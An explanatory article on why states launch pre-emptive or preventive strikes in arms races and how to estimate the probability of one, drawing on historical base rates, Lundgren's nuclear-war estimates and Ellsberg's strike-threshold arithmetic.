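# Pre-emptive strikes in arms races: why states strike first, and how to estimate the chance that a rival will

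## Pre-emptive, preventive and disarming strikes

In an arms race, rival states build up their weapons in response to one another. Occasionally one of them attacks first, and its leaders usually describe the attack as self-defence. A state makes a pre-emptive strike because it believes its rival is about to attack, as Israel did when it struck Egypt in 1967 and began the Six-Day War. A state makes a preventive strike to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, although it expects no attack soon, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. A government that fears either kind of strike has to estimate how likely it is from partial evidence about what the other government is afraid of.

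*Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force by the American research organisation RAND, treats pre-emptive and preventive strikes as ends of one scale, which it calls "anticipatory attack". In both cases the motive is defensive. The attacker thinks a fight is coming, or is too likely to come, and wants to fight it on better terms. This excludes much ordinary aggression, such as Germany's invasion of Norway in 1940, which was meant to strengthen its flank before it attacked France and can be explained without mutual fear. An estimate that covers only pre-emptive and preventive strikes is therefore lower than the chance of being attacked for any reason.

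Whether a war counts as preventive can depend on the definition. RAND excludes Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor because Japan wanted to keep the US Navy from interfering with a conquest it had already planned. Yet the same RAND book, in summarising the views of historians of great-power war, lists Japan's war on the United States among eight preventive wars since 1792. The historians count any war that a state fights to avoid relative decline, while RAND also requires that the state fear a later attack. Anyone counting past cases has to choose between these definitions first.

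Politicians have blurred the words further. International law has traditionally accepted truly pre-emptive attacks as self-defence and mostly condemns preventive ones, so a government that strikes first gains by calling the strike pre-emptive. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 stretched "preemption" to cover threats that were far from imminent, and Washington then used the word for its 2003 invasion of Iraq, which was preventive. In March 2026 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, defended the American attack on Iran as a way to blunt the retaliation that would follow an expected Israeli strike. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) rejects that argument on the ground that the United States had planned the Israeli strike jointly with Israel. It adds that international lawyers call the pre-emptive kind "anticipatory" self-defence,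 which is narrower than RAND's use of the same adjective. An attacker's beliefs about its target's plans, and when it held them, are much better evidence of its motive than the label it gives the strike.

### Two fears, two sets of warning signs

A government considering a pre-emptive strike wants to know what its adversary will do in the next hours or days. The forces that matter already exist, so counting them is fairly straightforward, if not easy. Judging intentions is harder because, as RAND points out, even conspicuous preparations may be the prelude to an attack, a feint or a defensive measure.

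The chance of such a strike depends on what the rival believes about the estimator's own side. She may know for certain that her government plans no attack, but this helps her very little unless the rival knows it too. Some of the signs to watch are therefore her own government's actions, such as an exercise, a raised alert or a speech, which a frightened rival could mistake for preparation for an attack. Others are in the rival's behaviour, and these may appear only shortly before the strike.

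A preventive attacker acts on a forecast of the weapons its target will have in some years' time, which nobody can observe. The target's intentions may be simpler to judge, because leaders tend to infer them from general beliefs about a regime, an ideology or the distribution of power, and seldom from specific intelligence about long-term plans. If the possible harm is large enough, as with a hostile neighbour's first nuclear weapons, leaders may strike because the target might attack, even if they do not believe it will.

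Such forecasts can start wars even when they are wrong. German leaders in 1914 believed that rapid industrialisation would soon make Russia too strong to defeat. RAND notes that they overestimated the pace, but that the error mattered only after the decision, since leaders act on what they perceive. To predict a preventive strike, an estimator has to reconstruct the rival's forecast, mistakes included, because her own more accurate one may mislead her. The signs of a preventive strike also develop more slowly than those of a pre-emptive one. They might include a reactor nearing its start date or an argument in the rival's capital about how long it can safely wait.

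The two estimates also rest on evidence of different quality. According to an essay from the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, observed preparations rarely make war certain, but they are better evidence than the guesses about the distant future behind a preventive war. Better spying can reduce uncertainty about a rival's current plans, but it helps much less in predicting what the rival will do years from now, which depends on decisions nobody has yet made.

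A state's motive usually matches how imminent the threat is, since a state that expects no attack soon can wait and pre-empt later if the danger grows. It still has reason to hurry if it faces a closing window, a period after which a strike would be too difficult or dangerous. The threats from Osirak and from the Soviet missiles that the United States found in Cuba in 1962 were long-term, but the chance to remove them by force was short. In such cases a preventive motive is as urgent as a pre-emptive one, and slow warning signs may give way to fast ones with little notice. German leaders had both motives in July 1914, because they also believed that whichever army moved first would have the advantage.

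### What a strike can destroy, and what survives

"Pre-emptive" and "preventive" describe an attacker's reason for striking. A disarming strike, which can be made for either reason, aims to destroy the target's means of retaliating or its weapons programme. The strike is incomplete if part of what it aimed to destroy survives. Israel's opening raids in 1967 devastated the Arab air forces. Its aircraft later destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, though how far that delayed an Iraqi bomb is disputed.

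How much a strike must destroy depends on whether the target already has nuclear weapons. When the target is still developing them, RAND judges that limited force may be enough if the attacker only wants to cripple the programme for a substantial time. Once the target has them, destroying every weapon is likely to be the minimum requirement except in the most desperate circumstances.

Second-strike capability is the name for forces that can survive an attack and still do unacceptable damage to the attacker. The concept became prominent in the late 1950s. Wohlstetter (1958), writing at RAND, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that two nuclear powers would not deter each other automatically, as many commentators assumed: "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." A journalist had written that aggression would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand missiles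 and the Americans only ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that this example assumed the ten bombs would be delivered. Even if the bombers were dispersed to ten bases and each put in a strong shelter, the chance that any particular one survived an attack of that size would be around one in a million.

Survival is only one of the hurdles he listed. A retaliatory force must also run safely and affordably in peacetime, including through false alarms. After an attack, its commanders must still be able to decide to retaliate and pass on the order. Its weapons must have the range to reach enemy territory, get through air defences and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. A potential attacker can look for the weakest of these points, so a count of surviving weapons overstates what retaliation would do.

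The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving, since about 200 of the 2,000 could be expected to survive. The larger force looks ten times as strong in peacetime, but it is a more inviting target because a successful first strike would destroy nine-tenths of it.

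First-strike advantage is how much better off a state expects to be if it attacks than if it lets its adversary attack at a time and in a way of the adversary's choosing. The comparison is with being attacked, not with remaining at peace. In 1962 American leaders might have preferred striking first to being struck, but they regarded either as far worse than the status quo, so even slight doubt that war was inevitable gave them reason to look for a way out. RAND therefore also considers how certain the attacker is that it will otherwise be attacked. The less certain it is, the less the advantage should count. Political damage also counts. In October 1973 Israel decided against a pre-emptive attack on Egypt because it expected the diplomatic damage to outweigh a considerable military gain.

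### Crisis stability

When both sides would gain a large advantage by striking first, a quarrel about something else can turn into a war that neither wants. Schelling compared this with gunfights in the Old West, where either man could kill the other with a pistol but it was not certain that both would die, so each had reason to draw first. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back with unimpaired aim, they would gain little by drawing first. In his account, a balance of terror is stable only when neither side can destroy the other's ability to retaliate by striking first.

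Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, defines a crisis as stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so. The definition can also be applied to conventional forces, and scholars have used the same reasoning to study the armies of 1914. Because it includes what each side believes, it is much broader than first-strike stability, which is what Cold War analysts mostly measured. They modelled nuclear exchanges and compared the results of attacking and waiting, to see whether technical facts such as the hardness of missile silos and the accuracy of warheads would reward an attacker. Acton considers first-strike stability necessary for crisis stability but not sufficient, because the analysts left out panic, bad advice and misread messages, which nobody could quantify. He also thinks that a frightened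 state is more likely to use a few nuclear weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt a full disarming strike. If he is right, a forecast that covers only disarming strikes would miss the more likely event.

Critics have long objected that wars come from political conflict and hardly ever from the properties of weapons. Acton accepts this and claims only that this kind of instability matters once relations have broken down for some other reason. This seems right, and it means that vulnerable forces on both sides justify a high probability of a strike only if there is also a serious quarrel.

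Governments that create danger on purpose also complicate the estimate. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, recalls that Schelling, while he was writing about stability, sent President Kennedy a memo on the 1961 Berlin crisis that recommended using nuclear weapons to bargain by raising the risk for Moscow. A state that follows such advice will show some of the same signs as a state that is about to attack, so anyone estimating the chance of a strike has to allow for bluffing.

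### Who needs the estimate

The first user is the government that may be hit. Within hours or days it can raise the alert level of its forces and disperse them by moving bombers to other airfields, sending submarines to sea and driving mobile missiles out of their garrisons. In one of several cases Acton gives, China's defence minister, Lin Biao, put his country's nuclear forces on alert on 18 October 1969 because he feared an imminent Soviet attack. In another, the United States raised the alert at five bomber bases in August 1978 and then dispersed aircraft from them, after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast.

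These measures make a disarming strike harder, but they can also bring a war closer. An adversary may read dispersal as preparation to attack, and weapons on the move carry a higher risk of accidental or unauthorised launch, especially if commanders have received authority to fire in advance. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, describes how by October 1957 the head of the US bomber force was placing up to a third of it on fifteen-minute alert, so that a surprise attack could not catch it on the ground. Bombers that take off at the first warning will sometimes take off on a false alarm. Wohlstetter had therefore proposed that they fly to a fixed point and continue only if they received a further order. When the National Security Council heard the plan in April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets could tell such a flight from a real attack, and whether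 they might launch their own weapons if they could not. That month the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, publicly described a scenario in which two bomber fleets, each airborne by mistake, met over the Arctic. Overestimating the chance of an attack can therefore help to cause one, while underestimating it leaves the bombers exposed. CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, notes that routine preparations can also conflict with the political steps that leaders are taking to avoid war.

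Allies need a numerical estimate of the chance of a strike because they may have to decide whether to send forces in time to discourage an attack, as the United States did in late 1994 when Iraqi troops moved towards Kuwait. They may also have to decide whether to keep hosting another country's forces. In 1958 the British parliament and press were debating the risks of hosting American nuclear bombers, because such bases are targets.

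Mediators and the threatened government have a third tool in reassurance. Schelling observed that a state with no plan for a surprise attack has an interest in letting its enemy see that. He had in mind the American "open skies" proposal of 1955, under which each side would have let the other inspect its territory from the air. Such reassurance addresses the fear behind a pre-emptive strike. It does little to stop a preventive one, because seeing no preparations for attack today does not ease a government's worry about its rival's strength in five years. That government would want limits on the programme itself. A mediator who estimates the probability of a strike roughly correctly but mistakes the motive may therefore use the available weeks to pursue the wrong offer.

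### Probability, odds and the order of work

A probability of 20 per cent means that the forecaster expects an attack in about twenty out of a hundred similar situations. Odds express the same judgement as the ratio of the chance of an attack to the chance of no attack, here 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two turns odds back into a probability: 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2.

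The estimate then goes in this order:

1. State the question so precisely that anyone could later answer it yes or no, and take a starting probability from past cases.
2. Put yourself in the potential attacker's place, and judge whether its strike would disarm the target and what retaliation would cost.
3. Estimate the setback, the time by which the strike would delay the target's programme. The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 are a recent test of this calculation and of the one before it.
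4. Allow for mutual fear, which Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, tried to capture in a model of two rational players.
5. Ask whether a window is closing, and whether either side is racing to finish a weapon before it does.
6. Revise the odds as warning signs arrive.
7. Combine the parts into one number, act on it, and score it once the outcome is known.
8. If the rivals are competing over a technology such as advanced AI, work out how much of the military pattern still applies.

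## Stating the question and finding a starting probability in past cases

In the early 1980s officials in Islamabad had good reason to ask whether India would attack Pakistan, but that question is too loose to forecast. It leaves unclear whether a border skirmish counts and has no end date, so two analysts who both answered "30 per cent" could have meant different things. A usable version would be "Will Indian armed forces, alone or with another state's, bomb or fire missiles at the Kahuta uranium enrichment plant before 1 January 1985?" The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved plans for such a strike and that India called it off at the last minute. The answer was no, though a forecast of 40 per cent might have been reasonable.

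The wording of the question should take into account who might attack. India wanted to raid the Kahuta plant jointly with Israel. If Israel had destroyed it alone, the answer to "Will India attack Kahuta?" would have been no. Pakistan might have done better to ask whether anyone would attack the plant.

Past cases also show how many kinds of attack could count as a strike. Saboteurs sank a ferry carrying German heavy water in 1944. Iranian jets hit Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1980 and did only minor damage. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona plant in 1991 and missed by a wide margin. A strike is easiest to define by the act (sending aircraft, missiles or saboteurs against a named site) because people can argue about the damage for years. It is best to leave the attacker's motive out of the wording, since governments describe their attacks in flattering terms. The question should also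 name the evidence that will settle it. After Israel bombed a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in September 2007, Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more.

Successive estimates are comparable only if the date and the event stay fixed. The definition of the event shifted during a CIA forecasting exercise in 1969.

Finally, the chance of a strike depends on what the estimator's own side does. William Perry, the US defence secretary in 1994, later said that the United States had been "prepared to risk a war" that year to stop North Korea's nuclear programme. A diplomatic agreement ended the crisis. A forecaster in Pyongyang that spring needed two estimates of the chance of an American strike, one if the talks failed and one if they succeeded. If she put the chance at 30 per cent after failure and 2 per cent after success, and thought the two outcomes equally likely,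 her overall estimate would be 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 2 = 16 per cent. Her government would need the separate estimates to see that a deal would cut the risk by 28 percentage points.

Past cases are a poor guide to how dispersing bombers would change the chance of an attack. Governments disperse their bombers mostly when they are already in danger, so attacks will be more common after dispersals even if dispersing prevents some of them.

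### Converting between periods

A yearly probability can be turned into a monthly one if the risk is the same in every month. To get through the year without an attack, a state has to get through twelve months in a row, so the chance of a quiet year is the chance of a quiet month multiplied by itself twelve times. This gives

monthly probability = 1 − (1 − yearly probability)^(1/12)

A risk of 10 per cent a year is equivalent to about 0.87 per cent a month. Dividing by twelve gives 0.83, which is close enough. The shortcut is inaccurate when the risk is large. A risk of 5 per cent a month comes to 46 per cent over a year, but multiplying by twelve gives 60.

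It is a mistake to assume constant risk when the rival has a reason to prefer particular dates. A preventive attacker may want to hit a reactor before it starts up, as Israel did at al-Kibar. A risk of 10 per cent a year could then be spread as 3.1 per cent in each of the two months before the start date and 0.4 per cent in each of the other ten. A government that used the monthly average would greatly underestimate the risk in those two months and overestimate it in the rest of the year.

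It is also a mistake to assume a constant monthly risk when the estimator does not know whether the rival has an active plan to strike. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that it has one, that with a plan it has a 30 per cent chance of striking in any month, and that without one it will not strike. The estimated risk in the first month is 6 per cent. If three months pass without a strike, an active plan becomes less likely, and the estimated risk for the fourth month falls to 2.4 per cent, although nothing about the rival has changed.

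### How many wars began this way

Counts of past wars can provide a base rate. The political scientist Dan Reiter's 1995 article, *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, examined the 67 interstate wars fought between 1816 and 1980. Reiter called a war pre-emptive only if the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked in the short term. Three of the 67 wars (4.5 per cent) met this definition: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack in 1967.

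Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, estimated a much larger share. He used databases covering the 79 major interstate wars from 1816 to 1997, each with more than a thousand battle casualties. The databases record which state started each war and which states were "revisionist", meaning that they wanted to overturn the existing order. He counted a war as pre-emptive or preventive when a state content with the existing order attacked a revisionist one. Between 19 and 33 per cent of the wars qualified, depending on the coding rules, and his best estimate was 29 per cent, or about 23 wars.

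Most of the difference comes from preventive wars, which Reiter's count excludes. Lindley could not separate preventive from pre-emptive wars, because no database records how imminent a threat looked to the attacker. His rule also infers a motive from a state's general attitude, but a contented state may attack for other reasons, such as helping an ally. The attackers' relative power gives the rule some support. The states he classed as pre-emptive or preventive attackers had less than half the power of their targets, by an index of population, industry and military strength, whereas revisionist attackers had at least twice the power of theirs. States that attacked much stronger targets were probably afraid of something. Counting by the attackers' own explanations would produce a larger number still, because most countries that attack without immediate provocation believe they are acting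 preventively, as the Carnegie Council essay notes.

These percentages give the share of wars that began out of fear, not the chance of being attacked. Estimating that chance requires counting the occasions on which a war might have begun, including the many on which it did not. One of Lindley's databases lists about 2,300 disputes in which one state threatened, displayed or used military force against another. Dividing his 23 wars by that number gives 1 per cent, and dividing Reiter's three pre-emptive wars by it gives 0.13 per cent.

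### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The 2,300 include disputes over fishing boats, which have little in common with an arms race. Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer match for a state that fears a preventive strike. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Their statistical tests found that such cases were more likely if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if the state seeking the bomb had a highly autocratic government, or if the two states' foreign policy interests diverged.

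Past conflict almost certainly raises the risk, but the size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT, which keeps a public atlas of attempts to repeat published studies, records that a team reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same coefficient, 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. An interval of two standard errors either side runs from about 0.8 to 4.9, so the effect could be modest or enormous. Rerunning the code checks the arithmetic, but not whether the two scholars were right about which governments had "seriously considered" a strike.

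Fuhrmann's later survey counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Every target was a non-democracy, although several democracies, including Britain, France and India, built the bomb or considered building it. Among unfriendly states, a history of violence also seems to make an attack more likely. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, in part because the two countries had never fought a major war.

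The most surprising finding, which Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) report in the working paper that preceded the article, is that perceived threat drove states' decisions to attack, and the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter them. Yet Fuhrmann's own survey includes cases in which such consequences helped deter a strike. India held back from attacking Kahuta partly because officials feared international condemnation, and President George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb al-Kibar because he expected "severe blowback". The statistical result and these cases may be compatible if perceived threat determines which governments plan a strike and the expected consequences often determine whether they carry it out. If so, an estimator who already knows that a rival is planning a strike should give those consequences more weight than the statistical result suggests.

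Counts of these attacks depend on the definition. Malin (2009), in *Using Military Force to Prevent Proliferation*, lists nine, from the Allied attacks on German heavy water in 1942–44 to al-Kibar. He treats each wartime campaign as one case and includes the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 have since added to the record.

### Two starting numbers

Many of those attacks, such as Iraq's raids on Iran's Bushehr power plant in the 1980s, took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. They are of very little use for estimating the chance of a strike in peacetime. The table therefore includes only cases in which the two states were not already at war, the target had no established nuclear arsenal, and the possible attacker is known to have seriously considered a strike. Each pair of states counts once. The cases before Iran come from Fuhrmann's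 survey. The table excludes American strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 because they enforced the terms that ended a recent war.

| Possible attacker | Target | Period | Did it strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | early 1960s | No |
| Egypt | Israel | 1967 | No |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | No |
| Israel | Iraq | 1981 | Yes |
| India | Pakistan | 1982–87 | No |
| Pakistan | India | 1984 | No |
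| South Korea | North Korea | 1991 | No |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | No |
| Israel | Syria | 2007 | Yes |
| Israel | Iran | 2025–26 | Yes |
| United States | Iran | 2025–26 | Yes |

Four of the eleven cases ended in a strike, or 36 per cent. Before 2025, the count was two of nine, or 22 per cent. These are probabilities for a whole episode of planning. India's episode lasted about five years, and a 36 per cent chance over five years is equivalent to a constant chance of 8.6 per cent a year.

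The wars gave a rate of 1 per cent per dispute, so the two reference classes (sets of past cases used to supply a base rate) differ by a factor of more than thirty. Part of the gap arises because they count different events. The 1981 raid on Osirak, a well-known preventive strike, killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, far fewer than the thousand battle casualties that Lindley's databases require, so it does not appear in his count. The rest of the gap comes from selection, because a cabinet discussing target lists has already decided that the threat is grave and the operation may be feasible, and most disputes never get that far.

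The 36 per cent figure applies only to rivals that are seriously planning a strike, so the estimator can multiply it by the chance that her rival is doing so. If she puts that chance at 30 per cent, the result is about 11 per cent, to which she adds something close to zero for the case in which the rival has no plan. If she then finds new evidence about planning, she can change the 30 per cent and leave the 36 per cent as it is.

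### What the record leaves out

The table is better than a list of attacks, which has no denominator. Someone who looked only at Osirak and al-Kibar would conclude that states bomb their rivals' reactors. But the table has a milder form of the same fault, because plans that a government dropped in secret stay unknown until someone talks or an archive opens. Historians know of Moscow's wish to attack a South African plant because Moscow asked Washington for help. If it had dropped the idea in private, the case might still be unknown. Missing cases of this kind make the 36 per cent figure too high.

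It is hard to say how serious a discussion must be to count as considering a strike. Fuhrmann notes that some members of the American elite called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper in the US Defense Department's files, argues that advocates of preventive war never got a serious hearing while the United States had a nuclear monopoly, probably mainly because Americans had a strong moral aversion to starting wars. It also mentions schemes that were never carried out, such as British talk of "Copenhagening" an enemy fleet, a reference to the Royal Navy's seizure of the Danish fleet in 1807. If idle talk like this counted, the rate would be much lower. Even splitting India's planning into the three occasions Fuhrmann mentions (1982, 1984 and 1986–87) lowers it from 36 to 31 per cent.

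The record is also small. With four strikes in eleven cases, a standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 11 to 69 per cent. The cases are not independent either. Israel was the possible attacker in three of them and struck each time. Other states struck once in eight cases, which is 12.5 per cent per episode, or 2.6 per cent a year over five years. The starting probability should probably be higher when the rival is Israel.

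The underlying rate may also be changing. Lindley found that pre-emptive and preventive wars made up 15 to 18 per cent of major wars from 1815 to 1900 and 30 to 39 per cent after 1945. RAND noted in 2006 that American leaders had occasionally considered anticipatory attacks and almost never launched them, but it expected preventive attacks by other states to become more common if the United States kept treating them as acceptable. Recent cases therefore deserve extra weight, which reduces the effective size of an already small sample.

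There are even fewer past cases in which the target had nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's survey lists three such targets that a state at peace with them thought of attacking: the Soviet Union in the 1950s, China in 1969 and Israel in 1981, when Libya looked for partners to avenge Osirak. None of the three was attacked as a result, but that does not make the probability zero. One common statistical convention adds half a case to both the strikes and the non-strikes, which gives 0.5 / 4, or 12.5 per cent. That number mostly reflects the convention, and a different convention would give a different number.

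### Estimates for nuclear war

Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, used the same convention to estimate how likely nuclear war had been since 1945, though none had occurred. His Bayesian method starts with a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. He considered three routes to nuclear war: a crisis that leads directly to it, a false alarm that a government mistakes for an attack, and a conventional war between great powers that escalates.

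For the crisis route, Lundgren began with two insiders' estimates of the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy reportedly put it between one in three and one in two, and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, at 1 per cent. Lundgren averaged them to get 21.3 per cent. He assumed that war would have required a major military provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba, followed by an even chance of escalation. Because no such provocation occurred, he lowered his estimate to 11.5 per cent. He treated the other Cold War crises as together equal in danger to one more Cuban crisis, and because they also passed without nuclear war, he cut it again to 7.5 per cent.

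The estimate falls so fast because Lundgren gave the opinions very little weight, equivalent to about 1.2 past crises. If he had given them the weight of ten past crises, which is not obviously wrong either, one peaceful outcome would have lowered the estimate from 21.3 per cent to only about 19.

Lundgren found that false alarms contributed most of the danger during the Cold War. He judged that governments had mistaken a mishap for an attack only once. On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors, without hard evidence, that the alarm was false. Lundgren's estimate of the chance of nuclear war from a mishap over the 44 years of the Cold War is 34.9 per cent with this incident in the data and 14.6 per cent without it.

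Together, the crises and mishaps that actually occurred give a probability of 44.3 per cent, or 1.3 per cent a year. Lundgren's broader calculation, which also allows for crises and alarms that could have happened and for escalation from a conventional war, gives 60.9 per cent, or 2.1 per cent a year. Halving all seven assumptions behind the 44.3 per cent lowers it to 7.3 per cent, or about 0.2 per cent a year, and doubling them raises it to 91.2 per cent, or about 5.4 per cent a year.

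The conventional-war route also has a reference-class problem, because the estimated rate depends on the starting year. Two general wars among the great powers began between 1815 and 1945. The rate for each year that began in peace is 1.7 per cent if the count starts in 1815, but 5 per cent if it starts in 1895. Lundgren started in 1855 and settled on 2.5 per cent.

Earlier work on false alarms produced higher estimates. In the 1980s Michael Wallace, Brian Crissey and Linn Sennott used American data from 1978 to 1983 to put the chance of accidental nuclear war during a thirty-day crisis at about 50 per cent. Lundgren puts the chance of nuclear war from all causes at 36.9 per cent for a crisis as severe as Cuba in the years when both sides were under pressure to launch on warning of an attack. For Cuba itself he gives 14.1 per cent. These estimates rest on different data and methods, but they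 all imply that a month of crisis can hold more risk than years of calm, which is another reason not to assume a constant rate.

Lundgren's headline figures don't measure the chance of a first strike. They exclude surprise nuclear attacks in peacetime, including preventive strikes. His mishap route concerns a state that believes an attack has already begun. The closest match is his 7.5 per cent for a deliberate war arising from a crisis like Cuba, but that covers every way a crisis could lead to deliberate nuclear war, so the share due to pre-emption must be smaller.

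## Whether a strike would disarm the rival, and what retaliation would cost

The base rate of 36 per cent is an average over attackers with very different prospects. To adjust it, the estimator has to work out what the rival expects to lose if it attacks, and what it expects to lose if it waits and the estimator's government attacks first. The loss from attacking depends mostly on how many of that government's weapons the strike would miss.

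### The strike threshold

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, set out the arithmetic of striking first in a talk to American economists. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg 1960) gives each side two options, Strike and Wait, and allows three outcomes: the state strikes first, its opponent strikes first, or neither does.

Suppose that peace costs the state nothing, that striking first costs it F, and that suffering its opponent's first strike costs it S. Let q be the chance, in the minds of its leaders, that the opponent will attack if they wait. Waiting then has an expected cost of q × S. Striking costs F whatever the opponent was planning. Striking first therefore looks better when q × S is greater than F, or

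q > q* = F / S

This q* is the strike threshold, which Ellsberg called the "critical risk". If F is a quarter of S, a strike looks attractive once the leaders put the chance of being attacked above 25 per cent. If striking first would not reduce their losses, F equals S, the threshold is 1, and they have no reason to strike first even when they are certain that an attack is coming. Ellsberg wanted the Soviet Union in that position, and he thought the United States could come close to putting it there by relying on missile submarines, hardened or mobile launchers, and bombers kept in the air.

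He also showed how a new weapon could make a Soviet first strike more likely. Suppose the United States put missiles in Europe on fixed, unprotected launchers. Soviet missiles could destroy them without warning, so the American missiles would add almost nothing to F, the Soviet loss from striking first. They would add a good deal to S, the Soviet loss if the Americans struck first, so the Soviet threshold would fall.

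A state that is losing a limited war, or that faces an uprising at home, suffers even if nobody attacks it. If that loss is P, the threshold becomes (F − P) / (S − P). With F at 4 and S at 16, a rise in P from 0 to 2 lowers the threshold from 25 to 14 per cent, so the estimator should follow the rival's political troubles as well as its missiles. If P is greater than F, the threshold is negative, and the rival would rather strike even if it is sure its opponent never will. Ellsberg did not rule this out, citing Wohlstetter's point that if the Russians launched a surprise attack on a badly protected American force, they might suffer less than they had in the past.

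For a preventive strike, the rival's q is the chance that the target attacks at any time after it grows strong, a period of years. The formula assumes that the strike ends the danger for good, but the target may rebuild.

### Counting the survivors

Suppose the estimator's government has 20 nuclear weapons. The rival's strike destroys each one with probability k, independently of the others, and 80 per cent of the survivors reach their targets. The rival loses one unit for each weapon that arrives. It also loses 0.8 units in other ways, such as through sanctions and lost allies. If the estimator's government attacked first with all 20 weapons, 16 would arrive, so S is 16.

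With k at 0.9, two weapons survive on average and 1.6 arrive. F is 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.4, and the threshold is 2.4 / 16 = 0.15. The chance that no weapon survives is 0.9^20, or 12 per cent, so the strike would fail to disarm the target about seven times in eight. The formula still favours striking if the rival puts the chance of being attacked above 15 per cent, because 1.6 is small compared with 16.

Few leaders would do the sum that way if each unit stood for a city. Suppose the first weapon to arrive accounts for 12 of the 16 units, and the other fifteen share the remaining 4. Each of the 20 weapons has an 8 per cent chance of both surviving and arriving, so the chance that none arrives is 0.92 to the power of 20, or 19 per cent. This leaves the rival with an 81 per cent chance of losing at least 12 units. Adding the smaller losses from further weapons and the other costs of 0.8 brings F to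 about 10.7 and the threshold to about two thirds.

| Chance of destroying each weapon (k) | Average survivors | Chance that none survives | q* if every arriving weapon costs the same | q* if the first costs 12 of 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | about 1 in a million | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 12% | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The last column shows how a few surviving weapons can deter. A rival that fears the first retaliatory weapon far more than later ones would need a k of about 0.996 to bring its threshold down to 10 per cent, whereas a rival that gives every weapon equal weight would need only 0.95. Choosing between the columns requires a judgement about the rival's leaders, which can matter more than another year of counting launchers.

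To turn the threshold into a chance of a strike, the estimator has to guess how frightened the rival is. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the rival puts q at about 0.05, a 25 per cent chance that it puts q at 0.20, and a 5 per cent chance that it puts q at 0.70. With a threshold of 0.15, there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival already prefers to strike. With a threshold of 0.67, the chance is 5 per cent. Leaders may still hesitate when they prefer to strike, or act on impulse or lose control of a subordinate when they should prefer to wait. For that reason Ellsberg wanted waiting to be better by a wide margin.

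The example also assumes that each weapon's fate is independent of the rest, which is often untrue. Suppose the strike has a 90 per cent chance of destroying every weapon, but otherwise the plan leaks in advance and it destroys none. The average number of survivors is still two, but F is now 0.1 × 16 + 0.8 = 2.4 and the threshold is 0.15 even for a rival that dreads the first weapon. If instead 18 of the weapons sit on land, where the strike is sure to destroy them, and two are at sea, where the rival cannot find them, the average is again two but the threshold is 0.78. A strike on any of these three forces could be described as "90 per cent effective". An estimator who learns that the rival's generals have promised 90 per cent should try to find out whether they mean each weapon's chance of being destroyed, the chance that the whole strike succeeds, or the share of weapons it would destroy.

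### First-strike stability

Ellsberg's ratio reappeared at RAND in the 1980s in a measure of the whole Soviet-American balance. Glenn Kent, the retired air force general who invented the measure, thought the usual test of deterrence was too easy to pass because it compared nuclear war only with peace, not with the prospect of being hit first. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) called the balance stable if neither superpower saw the other as motivated to strike first in a crisis.

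Kent and David Thaler developed the index in RAND's *First-Strike Stability*. They first calculated how many weapons each side would have left after the other's best opening attack. The attacker would start with the most rewarding targets, submarines in port, then strike bombers on the ground and missiles in silos. It would strike patrol areas at sea last because an attack there would destroy so little. Kent and Thaler then estimated the damage the surviving weapons could do, using curves that flatten as the best targets run out. On these curves, 2,000 weapons would destroy about 80 per cent of what the United States valued (people, industry, forces and leadership) but only about 55 per cent of the Soviet equivalent, which was more spread out.

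Each side's cost was the share of its own value that it lost, plus 0.3 times the share of its opponent's value that it failed to destroy. If both lost 70 per cent, the cost to each was 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.79. They divided each side's cost of going first by its cost of going second, and multiplied the two ratios to get the index. The index is 1 when neither side gains by going first, and 0 when one of them could fight the war at no cost to itself.

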